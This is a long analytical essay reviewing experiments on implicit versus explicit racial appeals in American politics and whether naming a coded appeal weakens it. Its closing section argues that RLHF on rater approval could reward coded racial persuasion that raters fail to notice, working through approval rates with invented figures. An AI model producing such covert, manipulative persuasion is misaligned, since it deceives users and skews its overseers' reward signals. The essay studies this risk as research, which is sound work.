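An experiment can find no effect because the message has none or because it never reached the participants. Mendelberg suspects the second. Researchers usually check for this problem with a manipulation check, a question that shows whether people took in the treatment as intended. Huber and Lapinski asked whether it is good for democracy that groups run "these types of ads", and scored the answers from 0 to 1, with 1 as the strongest objection. The explicit version scored only 0.07 higher than the implicit one in experiment A, and 0.06 higher in experiment B. With thousands of participants, such small differences can be statistically significant.

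The question is poorly suited to this purpose. Someone might object to the advertisement because of its racism, its position on welfare, or a general dislike of political advertising, and someone who saw nothing could still answer. But this criticism also weakens a finding Mendelberg would like to keep, that people reject explicit appeals, because Huber and Lapinski's evidence for it comes from the same question. The gap of 6 or 7 points is also too small to show outright rejection.

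Her more serious objection comes from an earlier study of non-racial campaign advertisements by Joshua Clinton and Lapinski, which Huber and Lapinski cite for their procedures. In its first wave, technical problems prevented 4,614 of 7,464 participants, or 62%, from receiving any advertisement. If the same thing happened in the racial experiments, only 38% of participants saw the message that the analysis assumes they saw. People who saw nothing cannot have reacted to it, so:

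measured effect = 0.38 × true effect + 0.62 × 0 = 0.38 × true effect

A true priming effect of 0.15, the size Mendelberg estimated in her Horton experiment, would appear as about 0.06. The study would also lose much of the advantage of its size, because the number of people needed to detect an effect rises with the square of the factor by which the effect shrinks. The last column below gives the number of people a study would need to have the same chance of detecting the effect if everyone in it had seen their advertisement.

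| Share who saw their advertisement | Measured effect, if the true effect is 0.15 | Equivalent sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 | 6,300 |
| 75% | 0.11 | about 3,500 |
| 38% | 0.06 | about 900 |

Even in the worst case, the study would have about 900 people, which is fairly large by the standards of the field, although they would be spread over two experiments and seven groups. The worst case may also be wrong, since Knowledge Networks told Mendelberg that 75% to 78% of participants in its most recent advertising studies had downloaded the advertisement. She replies that the figure doesn't apply to Huber and Lapinski because those studies were not academic. Clinton and Lapinski also knew which of their participants had received nothing, and used them as a comparison group. If Huber and Lapinski had similar records and took them into account, the objection would largely disappear.

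Huber and Lapinski found that people objected to the version with mismatched sound and picture about as much as to the explicit version, and concluded that these people had heard the narrator. But the two groups would also have given similar answers if most people in both had taken in nothing. Ineffective images are a less likely explanation for the null result. Mendelberg reports that when Franklin Gilliam used the same images in another study, opposition to welfare spending rose by 5 points.

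Huber and Lapinski (2008), in *Testing the Implicit-Explicit Model of Racialized Political Communication*, replied that the concerns about their experiments were unfounded. The objection about exposure is best treated as unproven because it relies on a failure rate from another study. But if that rate is even roughly right, the null result is much weaker evidence than a sample of 6,300 suggests.

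### What the earlier studies can settle

Mendelberg also argues that the null result conflicts with 17 public opinion experiments on more than 5,000 people, all of which found that racial cues had racial effects. One of the 17 is her survey analysis of the 1988 election rather than an experiment, which leaves 16 experiments with about 5,900 participants. Gilliam and Iyengar's crime report study accounts for two-fifths of these participants, and half of the experiments had 251 participants or fewer.

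Her table lists studies that found an effect, so they agree partly because of how she chose them. She mentions a contrary result only in a note. Jack Citrin, Donald Green and David Sears studied voters' reactions to a real Black candidate and found no racial priming. She thinks they missed it because they mishandled voters who answered "don't know" or refused to answer, some of whom were probably hiding their opposition to the candidate.

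Still, the experiments are good evidence that racial cues can affect political judgement. They used different cues, places and kinds of participant, so they are unlikely to all be mistaken. In one, Nicholas Valentino showed Los Angeles residents a crime story with a five-second shot of two suspects. When the suspects were Black, Asian or Hispanic, Bill Clinton's lead over Bob Dole was 22 points smaller than among people who saw no crime story. White suspects had no such effect. Thomas Nelson and Donald Kinder found that resentment had almost no influence on white students' views of affirmative action after they saw pictures of white people, but a very large influence after they saw unflattering pictures of Black people.

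The experiments are much weaker evidence that hints work better than open appeals, because most of them compared a hint with no racial cue or with a white face. Few included an explicit version, though Mendelberg's Michigan experiment and both of White's newspaper studies did. Mendelberg's second reply to Huber and Lapinski, *Racial Priming* (2008), reports their complaint that the literature reveals little about the difference between the two kinds of message. Huber and Lapinski have the stronger case on this point. Mendelberg had already written in her first reply that the question of implicit appeals was becoming secondary, and that the main issue was whether any racial cue has an effect.

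According to *Racial Priming*, both sides agreed by the end of the exchange that racial attitudes shape opinions on policy and that implicit messages can prime those attitudes, and they disagreed only about the effect of explicit messages. Mendelberg had by then conceded that her conclusion about explicit messages might be "too unqualified". She cited research by Vincent Hutchings and colleagues in which white Southern women mostly resisted such messages but white Southern men were receptive. *No, You're Playing the Race Card* (2019) later reported two experiments in which her model always failed for appeals against Black people.

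### When to ask about racial attitudes

Huber and Lapinski asked participants about race immediately before showing them the advertisement. They wrote, "We accept the risk of priming racial considerations with the pre-test." If the questions brought resentment to mind in every group, including those who then saw a harmless advertisement, the racial advertisements could add little effect. Mendelberg considers this a main reason for the null result.

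Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about race at the end, as White did, but then the message may change the answers. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that researchers often distort their results by analysing them according to something the treatment could have affected. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but if the message affects who is labelled "resentful", the people with that label may differ from one group to another.

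An invented example shows how this can produce a false priming effect. Suppose each group has 50 people high in resentment, whose average opposition to welfare is 0.70, and 50 people low in resentment, whose average is 0.30. The gap is 0.40. The message changes nobody's opinion of welfare, but it irritates ten of the low-resentment people into giving more resentful answers. These ten oppose welfare strongly, with an average of 0.70. Once they are counted as high in resentment, the high-resentment average is still 0.70, but the average of the 40 people left in the low category falls to 0.20. The gap is now 0.50, and a researcher would report a priming effect of 0.10.

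The error can also go the other way. If the ten people who moved had averaged 0.30, the gap would have shrunk to 0.33, and the message would seem to have weakened the influence of resentment. Racial messages sometimes change racial attitudes. Gilliam and Iyengar found that the crime reports they showed increased racial resentment among white viewers.

Albertson and Jessee (2023), in *Moderator Placement in Survey Experiments*, have since tested how much the order matters. They repeated a well-known experiment in which some people hear about "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor". They randomly put the questions on racial resentment before or after the experiment. The order affected neither people's resentment scores nor how the effect of the wording varied with resentment.

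*Where to place sensitive questions* extends the test to five experiments, some on attitudes to Muslims and women. It finds that question order had some inconsistent effects, but these would rarely have changed a researcher's conclusion. It also describes a study more favourable to Mendelberg, in which Geoffrey Sheagley and Scott Clifford compared questions asked just before an experiment with the same questions asked in an earlier survey. The timing clearly mattered for only one attitude, racial resentment.

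Mendelberg's objection about order is therefore reasonable, but it probably can't explain the whole null result. The dispute is hard to settle partly because both sides predict much the same pattern. Mendelberg expects resentment to influence even people who saw a harmless advertisement, because the questionnaire has just primed them. Huber and Lapinski expect this too, at least among educated people, because those people bring their racial attitudes to policy questions anyway. Researchers could separate the explanations by measuring some participants' attitudes weeks earlier. If resentment still had as much influence on those of them who then saw the harmless advertisement, the questionnaire would not be the cause.

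Asking weeks earlier is also generally the best way out of the dilemma, though it costs more and some people don't come back for the second session. Mendelberg did this in her Horton experiment. *Where to place sensitive questions* found 19 articles on racial prejudice in leading political science journals from 2010 to early 2018, and seven of them also used separate sessions. When that isn't possible, researchers can randomly assign some people to be asked before and others after. Blackwell (2025) compares that design with the two fixed orders and works out a range within which the true effect must lie.

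### Why small samples estimate priming poorly

Racial priming is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the message depends on a person's level of resentment. Interactions are harder to estimate than ordinary effects. Suppose half of a sample sees the message, and half of each group is high in resentment. To measure ordinary persuasion, a researcher compares two averages, each based on half the sample. Measuring priming requires comparing the gap between high- and low-resentment people across the two groups, which takes four averages, each based on a quarter of the sample. The standard error is twice as large, so an equally precise estimate requires four times as many people.

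In a random sample, most people also have moderate levels of resentment, and few are at the extremes, where its influence would be easiest to see. Mendelberg avoided this problem in the Horton experiment by recruiting only students from the two ends of the scale. Even so, with 77 students, her estimate of 0.15 had a standard error of 0.08, which left it just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (about twice the standard error, or 0.16).

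If the true effect were 0.05, most studies of this size would find nothing significant, and any that found a significant effect in the right direction would overstate it at least threefold. If journals prefer significant results, the published studies will agree with one another and all exaggerate the effect. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points to growing evidence that imprecise studies are one reason social science findings fail to replicate.

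This problem is worse when comparing implicit with explicit messages, because a researcher has to test whether one priming effect is larger than another. Suppose an implicit message has an estimated effect of 0.17 and an explicit one 0.07, each with a standard error of 0.08. Only the first is statistically significant, but this does not show that the implicit message worked better. The difference between them is 0.10, and if the two share a control group, that difference also has a standard error of about 0.08, so chance could easily have produced it. The best argument for taking Huber and Lapinski seriously, despite the doubts about exposure, is that a reliable comparison needs thousands of people.

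### Learning that looks like priming

Even a precise estimate of a priming effect may be measuring something else. In *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (2009), Gabriel Lenz re-examined four cases in which an issue seemed to matter more to people's choice of candidate after a campaign or the news media drew attention to it. He used panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, and found little evidence of priming. Many people had instead learned where the candidates or parties stood on the issue, then adopted the position of the side they already preferred.

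One of his cases was the 2000 presidential election, in which the candidates argued over investing Social Security money in the stock market. A Bush supporter with no view on the matter might learn during the campaign that Bush favoured the idea, and adopt his position. Opinions on Social Security would then predict votes better than before. A researcher who sees only the stronger link may conclude that the campaign made voters weigh the issue more heavily, even though this voter chose the candidate before forming an opinion on the issue.

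Learning could have a similar effect in a racial experiment. If an advertisement tells viewers that an unfamiliar candidate opposes welfare, resentful viewers, who mostly oppose it too, will tend to support him. Resentment then predicts support for him, and d in the priming equation is positive. But these viewers may have only learned the candidate's position, without thinking about race any more than before.

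Lenz's argument is strong against studies that compare a political message with no message or with one on another subject, as the Horton experiment did. It is weaker when every version uses the same script, because viewers of the Black and white versions learn the same thing about the candidate's policy, though the pictures might still suggest whose side he is on. Hurwitz and Peffley's prison question is one of the better pieces of evidence for priming because it has no candidate to learn about or follow. The same problem could arise in a test of AI answers. If raters' resentment predicts their opinions better after they read an answer about welfare, the answer may have hinted at race, or it may just have explained the policy.

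### Looking for the mechanism in the brain

Opinions are indirect evidence about what goes on in a person's mind, so Gonzalez and Haas (2024), in *The neural mechanisms of race priming in American politics*, scanned the brains of 27 white adults. On each of 160 trials, participants read a trivial fact about a man applying for government aid, such as that he hums while eating, and rated how strongly they supported helping him. A Black or white face appeared before each fact. In half of the trials, the face was visible for one second, and participants knew that it was the applicant's. In the other half, it flashed for 30 milliseconds between patterns of random dots, and participants had been told only about the dots.

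Mendelberg's theory suggests that people restrain themselves when they are aware of race and react more automatically when they are not. The results supported the first prediction fairly well. When participants could see the faces, they had more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, which researchers associate with detecting conflict and handling emotion, and in parts of the prefrontal cortex associated with deliberate control. Participants whose ratings became more favourable to Black applicants when the faces were visible also tended to have more activity in the anterior cingulate and insula.

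The second half did not, because the amygdala, which responds to emotionally important things, was no more active when the faces were hidden. Participants also showed no bias against Black applicants when the faces were hidden, and slightly favoured them when the faces were visible. Gonzalez and Haas suggest that automatic reactions may have been about equally strong in both conditions, because political decisions are emotional anyway.

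With so few participants, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. Eleven participants also said they could make out the race of some of the faces that were meant to be hidden. The analysis compared visible with hidden faces without separating Black from white ones, so some of the extra activity it found may have come from seeing any face for a second and taking it into account. A face shown for 30 milliseconds is also a subliminal cue rather than an implicit appeal. A closer test of the theory would keep the picture visible throughout and change only whether the words mention race.

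## Whether naming a coded appeal takes away its force

Mendelberg's theory makes two claims about racial appeals. The wording claim is that an openly racial message influences people less than a hint does. The exposure claim is that a hint loses its force once somebody points out what it means. According to the theory, both effects occur because the voter becomes aware of race and so starts to apply the norm of equality. But either claim could be true without the other.

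When a candidate openly complains about Black people on welfare, voters don't have to interpret what he means. If he only shows a film of Black welfare recipients and a rival calls it racist, voters have to decide whether the rival is right. The rival usually has something to gain from the accusation, and the candidate can deny it. By then the film has had time to make an impression. Someone might recoil from the open complaint and still dismiss the accusation. For people overseeing AI systems, the claim that exposing a coded appeal weakens it matters more than the claim that people reject open appeals, because it concerns what a warning can do about a message that already exists.

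Most of the experiments in the dispute over Mendelberg's theory tested the wording claim. Huber and Lapinski, for example, compared implicit and explicit advertisements but never had anyone comment on them. For the exposure claim, Mendelberg relied largely on her comparison of surveys from before and after Jesse Jackson's accusation in 1988. Tokeshi and Mendelberg (2015), in *Countering Implicit Appeals*, point out that news reports began to mention Willie Horton's race at about the time of the accusation, so the surveys can't show whether the accusation or the explicit coverage mattered.

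### Which replies help an attacked candidate

Tokeshi and Mendelberg therefore tested exposure in an experiment. They invented Michael Wells, a governor running for the Senate. Participants read a news story in which his opponent attacked him for pardoning a former congressman with eight felony convictions, one of them for an assault that put a police officer in hospital. The story included a still from the opponent's advertisement, with Wells in a suit and the former congressman in a mug shot. Each man appeared as either Black or white. They blended photographs so that the Black and white versions of each man shared 60% of the same face.

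Participants rated both candidates from 0 to 100, read a second story, and rated them again. The second story gave one of these replies from Wells:

- He called the advertisement an attempt to "stir up racial fears" that divided people "race against race".
- He said the same thing without the references to race.
- He explained the pardon. The trial judge had recommended it, and a parole board with members from both parties had approved it 5–0.
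- He explained the pardon and also said that such attacks divided people by race.
- He ignored the attack and criticised his opponent's economic plan.
- He did not reply, and participants read about YouTube instead.

The outcome was the change in the gap between the two candidates' ratings. For example, a participant who went from 30 for Wells and 50 for his opponent to 40 and 35 moved 25 points towards Wells. The main study, in 2013, had 766 white participants, nearly all from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Because the researchers made 103 comparisons, they counted only results with a p-value below 0.01 as significant. In the table, "helped" means that the reply met this threshold, and Wells's race is listed before the criminal's.

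| Reply | White, Black | Black, Black | Black, white | White, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the attack racial | Helped | No clear gain | No clear gain | Not tested |
| Same words without race | No clear gain | No clear gain | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Explains the pardon | Helped | No clear gain | Helped | Helped |
| Explains and calls it racial | Helped | Helped | Helped | Not tested |
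| Changes the subject | Helped | No clear gain | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| No reply | No clear gain | No clear gain | No clear gain | No clear gain |

The best evidence that naming a coded appeal helps its target comes from the case of a white candidate linked to a Black criminal, as Dukakis was in 1988. Calling the attack racial helped the candidate, and significantly more than nearly identical words that left race out. General complaints about negative campaigning were apparently not enough.

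That result is fragile, though. A preliminary study with 670 white participants, in which Wells faced an opponent in a general election rather than a primary, found no clear benefit from calling the attack racial. This reply alone did not help a Black candidate in either study. The researchers wondered whether participants thought a Black candidate who mentioned race was less competent or more left-wing, but found no significant differences in either rating. *Rebuttals as deracializing strategies for African American and white candidates* (2020) reports the same contrast in two more survey experiments, where criticising the racial nature of an attack restored support for white candidates but not for African American ones.

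Explaining the pardon worked more consistently, helping in three of the four pairings in the main study and all four in the preliminary one. Since it also helped a white candidate linked to a white criminal, it can't have worked only by revealing a racial code. It probably worked because it answered the accusation. Someone who wants to limit the damage from a coded attack may therefore do better to check whether its overt argument is sound, perhaps without mentioning the hidden meaning at all.

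These participants were mostly young and educated, and Tokeshi and Mendelberg admit that such people are not the usual audience for an implicit appeal. The opponent also never replied to the accusation, so the experiment can't show how much of the accusation's benefit would remain after a reply like the one in the 2008 presidential campaign. Barack Obama suggested that one of John McCain's advertisements was meant to frighten voters because Obama "doesn't look like all those other presidents on the dollar bills", and McCain's spokesman, Rick Davis, replied that Obama had "played the race card".

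### Who changes their mind

Mendelberg's theory predicts that naming a coded appeal makes racial attitudes matter less, but a reply could help the attacked candidate without having that effect. Tokeshi and Mendelberg measured movement towards Wells, regardless of which participants moved. Before any reply, showing a Black criminal instead of a white one lowered support for the white candidate by about 0.13 among the most resentful participants, on a scale from −1 to 1. It raised his support by about 0.25 among the least resentful, perhaps because they disliked the attack. Much of the priming effect therefore came from people with little resentment, and a reply could win support from them without affecting the others.

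Different causes can produce the same average, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of an audience is low in resentment and half is high, and a candidate has just made a coded appeal. The figures show support for that candidate, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after someone calls the appeal racist.

| | Before the accusation | After, if resentful people censor themselves | After, if other people take offence |
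|---|---|---|---|
| Low resentment | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| High resentment | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gap | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The candidate loses 5 points in both cases, so a rival who cares only about votes would be equally happy with either. But in the last column, racial resentment predicts people's opinions better than it did before the accusation, so the accusation has made things worse if the aim is a judgement less affected by racial attitudes.

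The last column is close to the result of an experiment on the 2016 presidential election. In Banks and Hicks (2019), *The Effectiveness of a Racialized Counterstrategy*, a politician accused Donald Trump of making a racist appeal. Mendelberg's theory implies that racially conservative white people should respond by supporting Trump less. Banks and Hicks expected the accusation to persuade racial liberals instead, and it did. According to the summary in PoliSciData's *Does Calling Out Racial Appeals Work?*, they varied the accuser's party and race, and racially conservative white people did not reduce their support for Trump.

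This result is the most important evidence against the exposure claim because it separates the people the theory is about from everyone else. It also makes it more plausible that the voters who left Bush after Jackson spoke were mostly racial liberals, though Mendelberg's survey comparison is evidence against this.

Accusing a politician of racism may even increase support for him among racially resentful people. A 2019 opinion column in West Hawaii Today describes research by the political scientist Ashley Jardina during the 2016 campaign. When voters heard that some people opposed Trump "because he supports racism", those high in racial resentment became much more supportive of him. The term "white supremacist" did not have this effect. The column gives no numbers, so this is weaker evidence than the published experiments, but it suggests that the choice of label matters.

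Campaigners have reported better results from door-to-door conversations. *Exposing racism works better than silence* describes an experiment that Demos, an advocacy group, helped to design, in which activists visited 800 homes in Minnesota. They tested two answers to a candidate who argued for tax cuts and railed against "illegal aliens". One answer did not mention race. The other did, and it included the claim that the candidate wanted to "pit us against each other" to gain power for himself and kickbacks for his donors. Demos found that the second answer worked better. But that answer also gave the candidate a motive that might annoy even a voter who cares little about racism, so the experiment is better evidence for the answer as a whole than for mentioning race.

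### Whether open appeals still backfire

An accusation of racism can work only on people who mind racism in politics. Research on the wording claim gives some idea of how many people do, because those who mind should be put off by an openly racial message.

Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek (2018) ran four nationally representative survey experiments for *The changing norms of racial political rhetoric and the end of racial priming*. Racial attitudes had a large and stable influence on people's judgements, including approval of Barack Obama and of his health care law, whether people saw an implicit racial message, an explicit one or none. In the priming equation, b was large and d was close to zero.

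Inattention might explain Huber and Lapinski's result, but it can't easily explain this one, because participants noticed the racial content of the explicit messages much more readily than that of the implicit ones. Many of them recognised that a message was hostile and were no longer angered or disturbed by it. Mendelberg's theory holds that recognising such a message leads people to reject it, but here participants often recognised it without rejecting it.

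If racial attitudes are already fully active, a coded message adds little to their influence, so a warning about it can undo little. The warning would have to reduce resentment's constant influence, which is harder than cancelling the effect of one advertisement.

But the wording claim has held for some groups. *No, You're Playing the Race Card*, whose experiments took place before Trump's rise and after his election, reports that the distinction between implicit and explicit appeals always failed for messages about Black people, sometimes failed for messages about immigrants, and consistently held for messages about Latinos. The failures were partly due to tolerance of explicit appeals, but white participants were also good at spotting the racial content of an implicit appeal when it paired a group with an issue that politicians often link to that group.

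Tolerance and recognition are different reasons for the same null result. People who tolerate open appeals don't care that an appeal is coded, and people who recognise an old code already know what it means, so pointing it out may be useless in both cases. Exposure should work best against a code that few people have recognised, aimed at a group that people still think it wrong to attack.

New codes of this sort do appear. In *White by Another Name?*, Al-Kire, Miller and colleagues ran four experiments with 4,307 people on claims that American society is biased against Christians. Reading about such bias led white Christians, but not Black Christians, to perceive more bias against white people. White Christians also thought that a politician concerned about anti-Christian bias cared more about anti-white bias, so the signal can work without "white" or any other racial word.

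Anspach (2020, *Trumping the equality norm?*) tested how openly racial messages affect the way people talk about Black Americans. In October 2018 he measured the racial resentment of white Mechanical Turk users, then showed each one of three tweets by Trump. One praised the economy. Another complained about crime in inner cities without mentioning race. The third falsely claimed that Black people killed 81% of white homicide victims (the true figure was about 15%), next to a picture of a young Black man with a gun. Participants then chose from 44 adjectives to describe African Americans, after being told that the survey software had picked the group at random.

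Across the whole sample, the openly racist tweet made people choose about 14% fewer negative adjectives than the tweet about the economy, which suggests that the norm of equality still works on average. The coded tweet made no clear difference. Among the most resentful participants, however, the openly racist tweet raised the average number of negative adjectives chosen from 1.56 to 4.2. These participants also chose more of the four adjectives related to crime, such as "dangerous" and "cruel". They chose an average of 0.2 of them after the tweet about the economy, 0.73 after the openly racist tweet and 1.44 after the coded one.

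Anspach concludes that the norm has weakened, particularly among resentful people. But the results for the crime adjectives fit Mendelberg's theory better than this conclusion suggests, because the hint had about twice the effect of the open statement. The strict form of her theory still fails, because it predicts that the open statement would have no such effect. The tweets also differed in more than wording. Someone who believed the false statistic had a new reason to call Black people dangerous, which would be persuasion rather than priming.

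### Whether the norm has changed

Politicians and newspapers have become more open about race. Valentino, Newburg and Neuner analysed thousands of articles that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* published in the last weeks of each presidential campaign from 1984 to 2016. Explicitly negative statements about racial groups were unusually common in 2016. But coverage of these groups had been growing more negative for years, so Trump's campaign accelerated an existing trend. The study covers only what newspapers printed, which voters may have disapproved of.

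Surveys of prejudice give more direct evidence about the norm itself. *Changes in Americans' prejudices during the presidency of Donald Trump* reports 13 studies with more than 10,000 participants. Explicit racial and religious prejudice rose among Trump's supporters and fell among his opponents, and shifts in social norms appeared to explain both changes. If so, the two camps have moved towards different norms, rather than a single national norm becoming weaker, and an accusation that shames one camp may have no effect on the other.

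People's sense of what others accept can also change without their own attitudes changing. After the 2016 election, people thought it more acceptable to express prejudice against groups that Trump had attacked, although both Trump and Clinton voters reported less prejudice of their own. Sam Arnold, Christian Crandall and colleagues repeated this research around the 2024 election, in *Changing Norms Following the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026). They asked 362 participants before the election and 261 after it about 128 groups. Prejudice and its perceived acceptability were mostly stable, but acceptability rose for the groups that Trump had spoken of most negatively. The participants were undergraduates at a large midwestern university, according to PsyPost's *Donald Trump's 2024 election win increased the social acceptability of prejudice*, so they may not be typical of voters.

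A campaign that makes prejudice seem acceptable would immediately free people who censor themselves only because they fear disapproval. It would not necessarily affect people who believe in equality, who could still respond to accusations.

### Why an accusation might fail

Accusations may fail to move resentful voters for reasons other than a weaker norm. Party loyalty may override the norm, so that people excuse in their own candidate what they would condemn in an opponent. Or people may still condemn racism but no longer believe those who allege it. Jardina takes this last view, saying that "racist" has become a politicised term and that "crying racism is seen as crying wolf".

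*The "Racist Card"*, a paper listed for the American Sociological Association's August 2026 meeting, makes a similar argument. It proposes that conservative and Republican leaders have attacked the people who try to enforce the norm of equality, not the norm itself. According to the paper, these leaders persuade their supporters that Democrats and liberal groups call things racist for political gain or to silence conservative Christians. The paper draws on interviews, ethnographic work and experiments.

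These explanations predict different reactions, so researchers can test them against each other:

| Explanation | Reaction to an openly racist message | Reaction to an accusation about a coded one |
|---|---|---|
| The norm has weakened | People recognise it and don't mind | People may agree that it is racial, but don't mind |
| Party loyalty overrides the norm | People excuse it only from their own side | People reject it when their own side is accused |
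| Accusers have lost credibility | People still reject it | People don't believe the accuser |

The results on openly racial messages support the explanation that the norm against them has weakened, at least when the target is Black people. If the only problem were that accusers had lost credibility, people should still reject an openly racial message, which needs no accuser, but many in the experiments by Valentino and colleagues did not. The norm may not have weakened as much for messages about Latinos, since people still seem to distinguish hints from open attacks on them.

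Lost credibility explains some other results better. Jardina found that "racist" provoked a backlash but "white supremacist" did not, which would be odd if resentful voters had stopped caring about racism. Tokeshi and Mendelberg describe an experiment by Thomas Nelson and colleagues about a white police officer who shot a Black man. White participants were more likely to see the shooting as racist when a white politician said so than when a Black politician did. The facts and the norm were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how participants regarded the speaker. Some white people apparently think Black politicians are too quick to allege racism or have an interest in doing so.

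Party loyalty is harder to judge as an explanation. In Tokeshi and Mendelberg's main study, both candidates belonged to the participant's own party, so loyalty can't explain why calling the attack racial did not help Black candidates. Banks and Hicks varied the accuser's party, and racially conservative white people stood by Trump in either case. But a Republican who accuses the Republican candidate of racism may look like a traitor rather than a trustworthy witness, so loyalty could protect the candidate from accusers in both parties.

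All three explanations could be true of different people, and average results can't separate them. A better experiment would follow an accusation by asking people whether the message was racial and whether that was a reason to object to it. People who answer no to the first question doubt the accuser, and people who answer yes and then no have abandoned the norm or never held it. Varying which party's candidate sent the message would show how far loyalty affects either answer. Valenzuela and Reny (2021), in *Evolution of Experiments on Racial Priming*, treat two more basic questions as open: whether implicit messages still prime white Americans' racial attitudes, and how researchers can now design a message that really is implicit.

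### When exposure should work

An accusation weakens a coded appeal only if the listener holds the norm that the appeal violates. Someone who sees nothing wrong with judging a welfare programme by the race of its recipients will not be troubled to hear that an advertisement encourages it. The norm also has to cover the group that the appeal targets. The results on Black, Latino and immigrant targets suggest that the same American audience may apply the norm more strongly to some groups than to others, so evidence that naming one kind of coded appeal weakens it is poor evidence that naming another kind will.

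The listener also has to accept that the message means what the accuser says. Listeners accept this most easily for well-known codes, but many people already recognise those. A new code gives the accuser more to reveal, but the claim is harder to believe because the connection will seem far-fetched to anyone who hasn't met it before. It helps if the accuser gives reasons. In Tokeshi and Mendelberg's main study, the only reply that helped a Black candidate linked to a Black criminal was one that explained the pardon and called the attack racial. Participants could see that the attack had left out the judge and the parole board, so they had a reason to suspect it without taking the candidate's word about race.

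Trust in the accuser matters most when the evidence is thin. The candidate under attack is a poor accuser because he gains from being believed, and the experiments suggest that white audiences discount a Black candidate's accusation further. An ally might be more credible. When a Republican advertisement in 2012 claimed that Obama wanted to drop the work requirements from welfare, Bill Clinton called the claim misleading and set out the facts. Tokeshi and Mendelberg mention this as a case their experiments did not cover, because the candidate in them always replied for himself.

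If each of these conditions held independently for 70% of an audience, all three would hold for only about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). They are unlikely to be independent, though, because people who care most about racial equality are probably also the most likely to see a racial meaning and to trust someone who points it out. This overlap makes the share larger than 34%, but it concentrates the effect among people low in resentment, the pattern Banks and Hicks found.

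Naming a coded appeal could still do some good, because the people it moves are not always the resentful ones. Brown University (2019) describes research by Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer in which rhetoric about welfare moved white liberals more than white conservatives. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that conservatives are already very familiar with such rhetoric. If liberals are easier to sway with a coded appeal and also more willing to listen to a warning, a warning can protect them, even if it does nothing for people whose racial attitudes already shaped their opinions.

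## How training on human approval could favour coded persuasion

Journalists and rival candidates look for coded appeals in campaign advertisements and sometimes denounce them. In RLHF, a rater normally reads two answers, picks one and moves on. Such choices could make coded persuasion more common if five things are true:

1. The text that the model learned from contains coded phrasings, so the model sometimes produces them.
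2. Some raters hold attitudes that these phrasings activate.
3. When these raters don't notice the code, they approve of a coded answer more often than a plain one.
4. The reward model learns to give coded answers higher scores.
5. Training on those scores makes coded answers more common.

None of this requires the system to have understanding or intent. But the argument fails if any of its five premises is false, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

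### Coded phrases and receptive raters

The claim about training text is the easiest to accept, since a model that learned to write about welfare from American newspapers will sometimes use phrases such as "inner city". How often it does so matters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a related fault, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. It proves that, in an idealised version of RLHF, the size of the change depends on how often the original model already behaves this way, and that the reward can't amplify the behaviour if the model never shows it.

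There is also good evidence that some raters hold the relevant attitudes. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate social media posts, and measured their attitudes with items from the modern racism scale, which Mendelberg used in her Horton experiment. People with higher scores rated anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and less offensive (−0.51). However, the racial content of these posts was fairly explicit. In one, the writer asked why there was no white history month. The study links racial attitudes to ratings, but it doesn't show that a hint would activate those attitudes.

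Many raters also live outside the United States. Lodoen and Orchard (2025) report in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up half of OpenAI's crowd workers. If Khoo is right that the effect of "inner city" depends on who the listener thinks lives in inner cities, the phrase may not affect these raters.

### Whether a hint wins approval

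The claim that unnoticed hints win approval has the least support. Political scientists have mostly measured opinions about policies and candidates, but a rater has to say which of two texts is better. Someone can dislike food stamps and still recognise a well-written defence of them. The two judgements probably overlap when people work quickly, and Irving and Askell expected raters to answer direct questions mostly with fast, intuitive judgements.

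Racial priming alone would not make training favour coded phrases, because a reward model trained on all raters' choices learns from the combined result. If raters split evenly over "inner city", as racial conservatives and liberals did in the prison question, the reward model would not learn to favour the phrase, even though it had affected nearly every rater.

The effect of coded language also depends on what the argument supports. In White's food stamp experiment, the phrase "inner-city" made white participants with strong stereotypes less supportive of food stamps, even though the speaker was defending them. Raters like these might reward a coded attack on food stamps and mark down a coded defence. Training would then favour coded language mainly in arguments for policies that resentful people already like, and could make the model more persuasive on one side of an issue than the other.

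### A worked example

An invented example shows how noticing and attitudes interact. Suppose raters approve of a plain argument for cutting a welfare programme 50% of the time, meaning that they prefer it to some standard alternative in half of all comparisons. They approve of a coded version 58% of the time if they don't notice the code, but only 30% of the time if they do. If they notice it 10% of the time, its approval rate is:

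0.9 × 58% + 0.1 × 30% = 55.2%

The code raises the average score by 5.2 points, even though raters dislike it whenever they notice it. It adds 8 points when a rater misses it and subtracts 20 when a rater notices, so it lowers the average once raters notice it more than about 29% of the time (8 ÷ 28).

So far, every rater in the example holds the attitude that the code activates. Suppose now that only a third do. The others judge the coded version just like the plain one unless they notice the code, and then they too approve only 30% of the time. Their approval rate is 48%, and the rate for the whole pool is:

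1/3 × 55.2% + 2/3 × 48% = 50.4%

The advantage has almost disappeared, and coded language now stops helping once raters notice it about 12% of the time. Whether it helps therefore depends heavily on who the raters are and how often they notice it.

### What a reward model can learn from small preferences

The smaller a preference is, the more comparisons a reward model needs to pick it up. By the usual standard of two standard errors, it takes about 370 comparisons to tell an approval rate of 55.2% from one of 50%, and about 62,500 to tell 50.4% from 50%. Only comparisons that involve a coded answer count towards these totals.

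Large datasets do not remove this kind of bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that random errors tend to average out as the data grow, but a shift in one direction remains, even if raters work independently. They propose a hypothesis about raters under stress and a way to test it rather than report a finding, but the statistical point holds whatever causes the shift.

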